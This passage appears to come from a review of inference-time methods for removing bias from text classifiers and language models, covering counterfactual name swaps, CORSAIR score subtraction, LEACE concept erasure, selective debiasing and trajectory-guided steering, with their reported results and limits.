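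Yang and colleagues used BERT classifiers for film reviews to test six ways of calculating the new label. The program flagged 145 of 6,532 reviews from IMDB and 35 of 339 sentences from SST. The classifiers were much less accurate on flagged texts than on the rest (66 versus 93 percent on IMDB, 63 versus 89 percent on SST), so a difference between the copies is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong.

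There is little evidence that the new labels are more accurate. The best method on IMDB, the majority label, raised accuracy on the flagged reviews by 2.76 points, or four reviews. On SST, the same method got three fewer sentences right. The best method on SST used the highest-scoring half of the female copies and raised accuracy by 2.85 points, or one sentence. Nobody could have known in advance which method would work best on each dataset.

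The test for bias can also miss cases where the prediction depends on the name. If half of the men's names and half of the women's names get a positive label, the shares are equal, so the program keeps the original prediction.

BiasHeal preserves context better than masking because each copy is an ordinary sentence, with the rest of the text unchanged. But it doesn't handle proxies such as the cosmetics store or dialect, because they appear in every copy and their influence never shows up as a difference between copies. It also needs words with natural substitutes. A team could try replacing "mandate" with "rule", "plan" and "notice", but it would have to choose substitutes for every word on its list.

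### Subtracting what the classifier predicts from a blank text

Another approach is to estimate how much of a score comes from bias and subtract it. Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, did this with a method called CORSAIR, which obtains three sets of class scores for each text:

- f(x) comes from the full text.
- f(x̂) comes from a text with every word masked. It reflects label bias, the tendency to predict some classes whatever the text. In practice, the researchers used the average representation of the training texts as the blank text.
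- f(x̃) comes from the text with its main content words masked. It reflects keyword bias, the influence of the words that remain.

The corrected scores are

c(x) = f(x) − λ̂f(x̂) − λ̃f(x̃)

where λ̂ and λ̃ control how much to subtract. For example, a classifier might score a sentence 2.0 for angry and 1.5 for calm, the blank text 0.6 and 0.2, and the partly masked sentence 1.2 and 0.4. With both coefficients at 0.5, the corrected scores are 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 1.1 for angry and 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.2 for calm, so the label changes to calm.

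The method needs no retraining, but it does need class scores and a labelled validation set for choosing the coefficients that give the best F1. The researchers searched from −2 to 2, so they could select a negative coefficient, which would add the supposed bias instead of subtracting it.

On eleven datasets, the correction raised RoBERTa's average macro F1 from 68.6 to 69.8 percent. The largest gain was on financial texts, from 53.6 to 61.3. On hotel reviews, the dataset closest to sentiment analysis, F1 rose only from 77.67 to 77.69. F1 fell slightly on two small datasets. Weaker classifiers gained more, including an older convolutional network whose average rose from 30.1 to 35.3.

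Some of this gain comes from subtracting the blank text's scores, not from removing keyword bias. Those scores are the same for every input, so subtracting them shifts every prediction equally, as moving the decision threshold does. Qian and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on two of the weaker classifiers. Subtracting only keyword bias raised average F1 from 28.5 to 33.1 for one and lowered it from 45.3 to 40.8 for the other.

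Their measure of bias is also unreliable. It measures how far the predictions for texts containing a given word are from an even split across all classes. A classifier that gave every class the same probability would get a perfect score, and one that correctly linked "terrible" to bad reviews would look biased.

In principle, the method can partly account for both context and proxies, because it estimates the bias separately for each text from all the words that remain. But its choice of which words to mask is a problem for controversial topics. The program masks the words that matter most to the meaning, about 62 percent of the text, and leaves mostly function words and some adjectives. It would probably mask "mandate" as a content word, so the estimate of keyword bias would not include it. A team could reverse the masking, leaving only the words on its own list visible and subtracting the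 score they produce. Qian and colleagues did not test that version, and it would require a list again.

### Editing the representation instead of the text

A user with access to a classifier's internal representations can remove information from them directly. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced the most widely used method, least-squares concept erasure. It removes a chosen property, such as the writer's dialect, from the list of numbers that represents a text.

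LEACE first needs a set of texts labelled with the property. From these it calculates how each number varies with the others and with the property. It then works in three stages:

1. It rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated.
2. It finds the direction associated with the property and removes the text's position along it.
3. It reverses the rescaling.

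The edited representation is x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where x is the original representation, μ is the average representation, W rescales, P projects onto the direction associated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Suppose that after rescaling, a text is at (1.4, 0.3), the average is at (0, 0), and only the first number is related to dialect. The edit moves the text to (0, 0.3) in the rescaled coordinates.

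LEACE edits a text's representation so that no linear classifier can use it to predict a chosen property better than it could by ignoring the text. It makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that achieves this. Labels for the property are needed only to fit the edit, which can then be applied to unlabelled texts.

Editing the network's internal representation can handle proxies that a word list cannot, because it removes whatever linear trace of dialect the network has formed, whether that came from "goin", a missing "is" or a combination of words. It also preserves some context, since the network has already processed the whole sentence before the edit.

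Removing a property can also remove information the task needs if the two overlap. In the training data of one dataset of nurses and surgeons, 91 percent of the nurses were women and 86 percent of the surgeons were men, so removing the direction for gender also removes much of the information about profession.

### Editing only the suspect predictions

To limit the damage, *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) applies LEACE only to predictions that seem biased. It measures the difference between each prediction with and without the edit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/p̂) over the classes, where p is the original probability and p̂ the edited one.

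The method keeps the original prediction when its divergence from the edited prediction is below a threshold, and uses the edited one otherwise. For example, an edit that lowers the probability of anger from 0.80 to 0.75 gives a divergence of 0.007, while one that lowers it from 0.80 to 0.40 gives 0.33.

One test used tweets labelled happy or sad, with the writer's dialect as the property to remove. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in one dialect were happy and 80% in the other were sad. The other test used the biographies of nurses and surgeons. Fairness is 100 minus a measure of how much recall differs between the groups, so higher is better. Both groups had the same mix of classes in the test data below.

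| | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, fairness | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.9 | 69.5 | 92.4 | 89.7 |
| LEACE on every prediction | 73.0 | 77.6 | 63.8 | 74.8 |
| LEACE on suspect predictions | 73.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 97.5 |
| Adversarial training | 74.0 | 83.8 | 91.9 | 97.8 |

LEACE cut accuracy by almost 29 points and made the predictions less fair when it was applied to every biography, but it nearly matched adversarial training when applied to only 5 percent of them. On the tweets, editing 15 percent worked best. That was the largest share Kuzmin and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have worked better. Their control supports the selection method, because editing a random 15 percent of the tweets' predictions raised a combined score for accuracy and fairness from 70.7 to only 73.5, while editing the suspect 15 percent raised it to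 80.0.

Selective editing lowered accuracy from 79.1 to 71.8 percent on test tweets with the same imbalance as the training data. Dialect helps predict mood in such data, so a classifier that doesn't use it makes more mistakes.

Selective debiasing adds less than 1 percent to the running time and partly handles both context and proxies, but it needs more data than masking. Kuzmin and colleagues fitted LEACE on 20 percent of the training data, labelled by writer's group, and used further labelled texts to set the threshold. They did not test it on controversial topics. BERTopic's labels could perhaps replace the group labels, as they do in Mowery's adversarial training, but LEACE might then remove signs of emotion along with the topic.

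*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that LEACE's guarantee applies to all texts taken together, not within each class. The representations of happy tweets could still reveal the writer's dialect, even if those of happy and sad tweets combined do not. The fairness measure here compares groups' recall within each class, so erasing a property overall doesn't ensure equal treatment.

### Newer methods

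Other work tries to relax LEACE's limits. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes traces of a property that a linear method would miss. On biographies, it predicted professions roughly 13 to 18 percentage points better than competing methods at essentially the same level of erasure. It also improved the balance between fairness and accuracy on a sentiment dataset with dialect labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) replaces the group labels with people's free-form descriptions of themselves, which would help where such descriptions exist, but a new controversy doesn't come with any.

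*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies something like masking inside the network. It finds neurons that respond to irrelevant features of a text and sets them to their median values. Its models rate chatbot answers, so the results don't show whether the method would work for sentiment classifiers.

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) presents a way to correct a language model's yes-or-no answers without knowing which feature is misleading it. The paper tests the method on hospital records, where the model has to state whether a patient has a given disease. Changing only the patient's stated gender altered 25.1 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, though gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

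The method uses the margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", which can be estimated at each layer of the network. It compares the margin at an early layer with the one at the last:

- If they favour different answers, it leaves the prediction alone.
- If they favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a set amount, it pushes the prediction further towards that answer.
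- If they favour the same answer but the margin has not grown that much, it pushes against the answer, though only when the answer is "yes".

In the main experiment, the correction was as large as the early margin. If the margin was 1.2 at the early layer and 1.0 at the end, the correction lowered the final margin to −0.2, and the answer became "no".

The correction fixed 17.7 percent of the errors and made 1.3 percent of the correct answers wrong. It fixed 19.8 percent of the errors that disappeared when the gender changed, but only 4.9 percent of those that remained, so it mostly affected errors related to gender. Shifting every margin by the same amount did more harm than good at every strength and in both directions. This threshold control, which Mowery's studies lack, shows that the benefit came from choosing which predictions to correct.

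Merely instructing the model to rely on clinical findings changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Asking it to reason step by step made 47.5 percent of its correct answers wrong, though newer and larger models may respond better to such prompts.

Trajectory-guided steering can act on bias from context or proxies because it doesn't depend on any particular word. But it removed only a small part of the bias. Changing the gender still altered 21.5 percent of the answers afterwards, and for two of the 16 diseases that share rose. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers and some labelled examples for choosing its settings. Sakib and colleagues tested it only on medical and biomedical texts, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.
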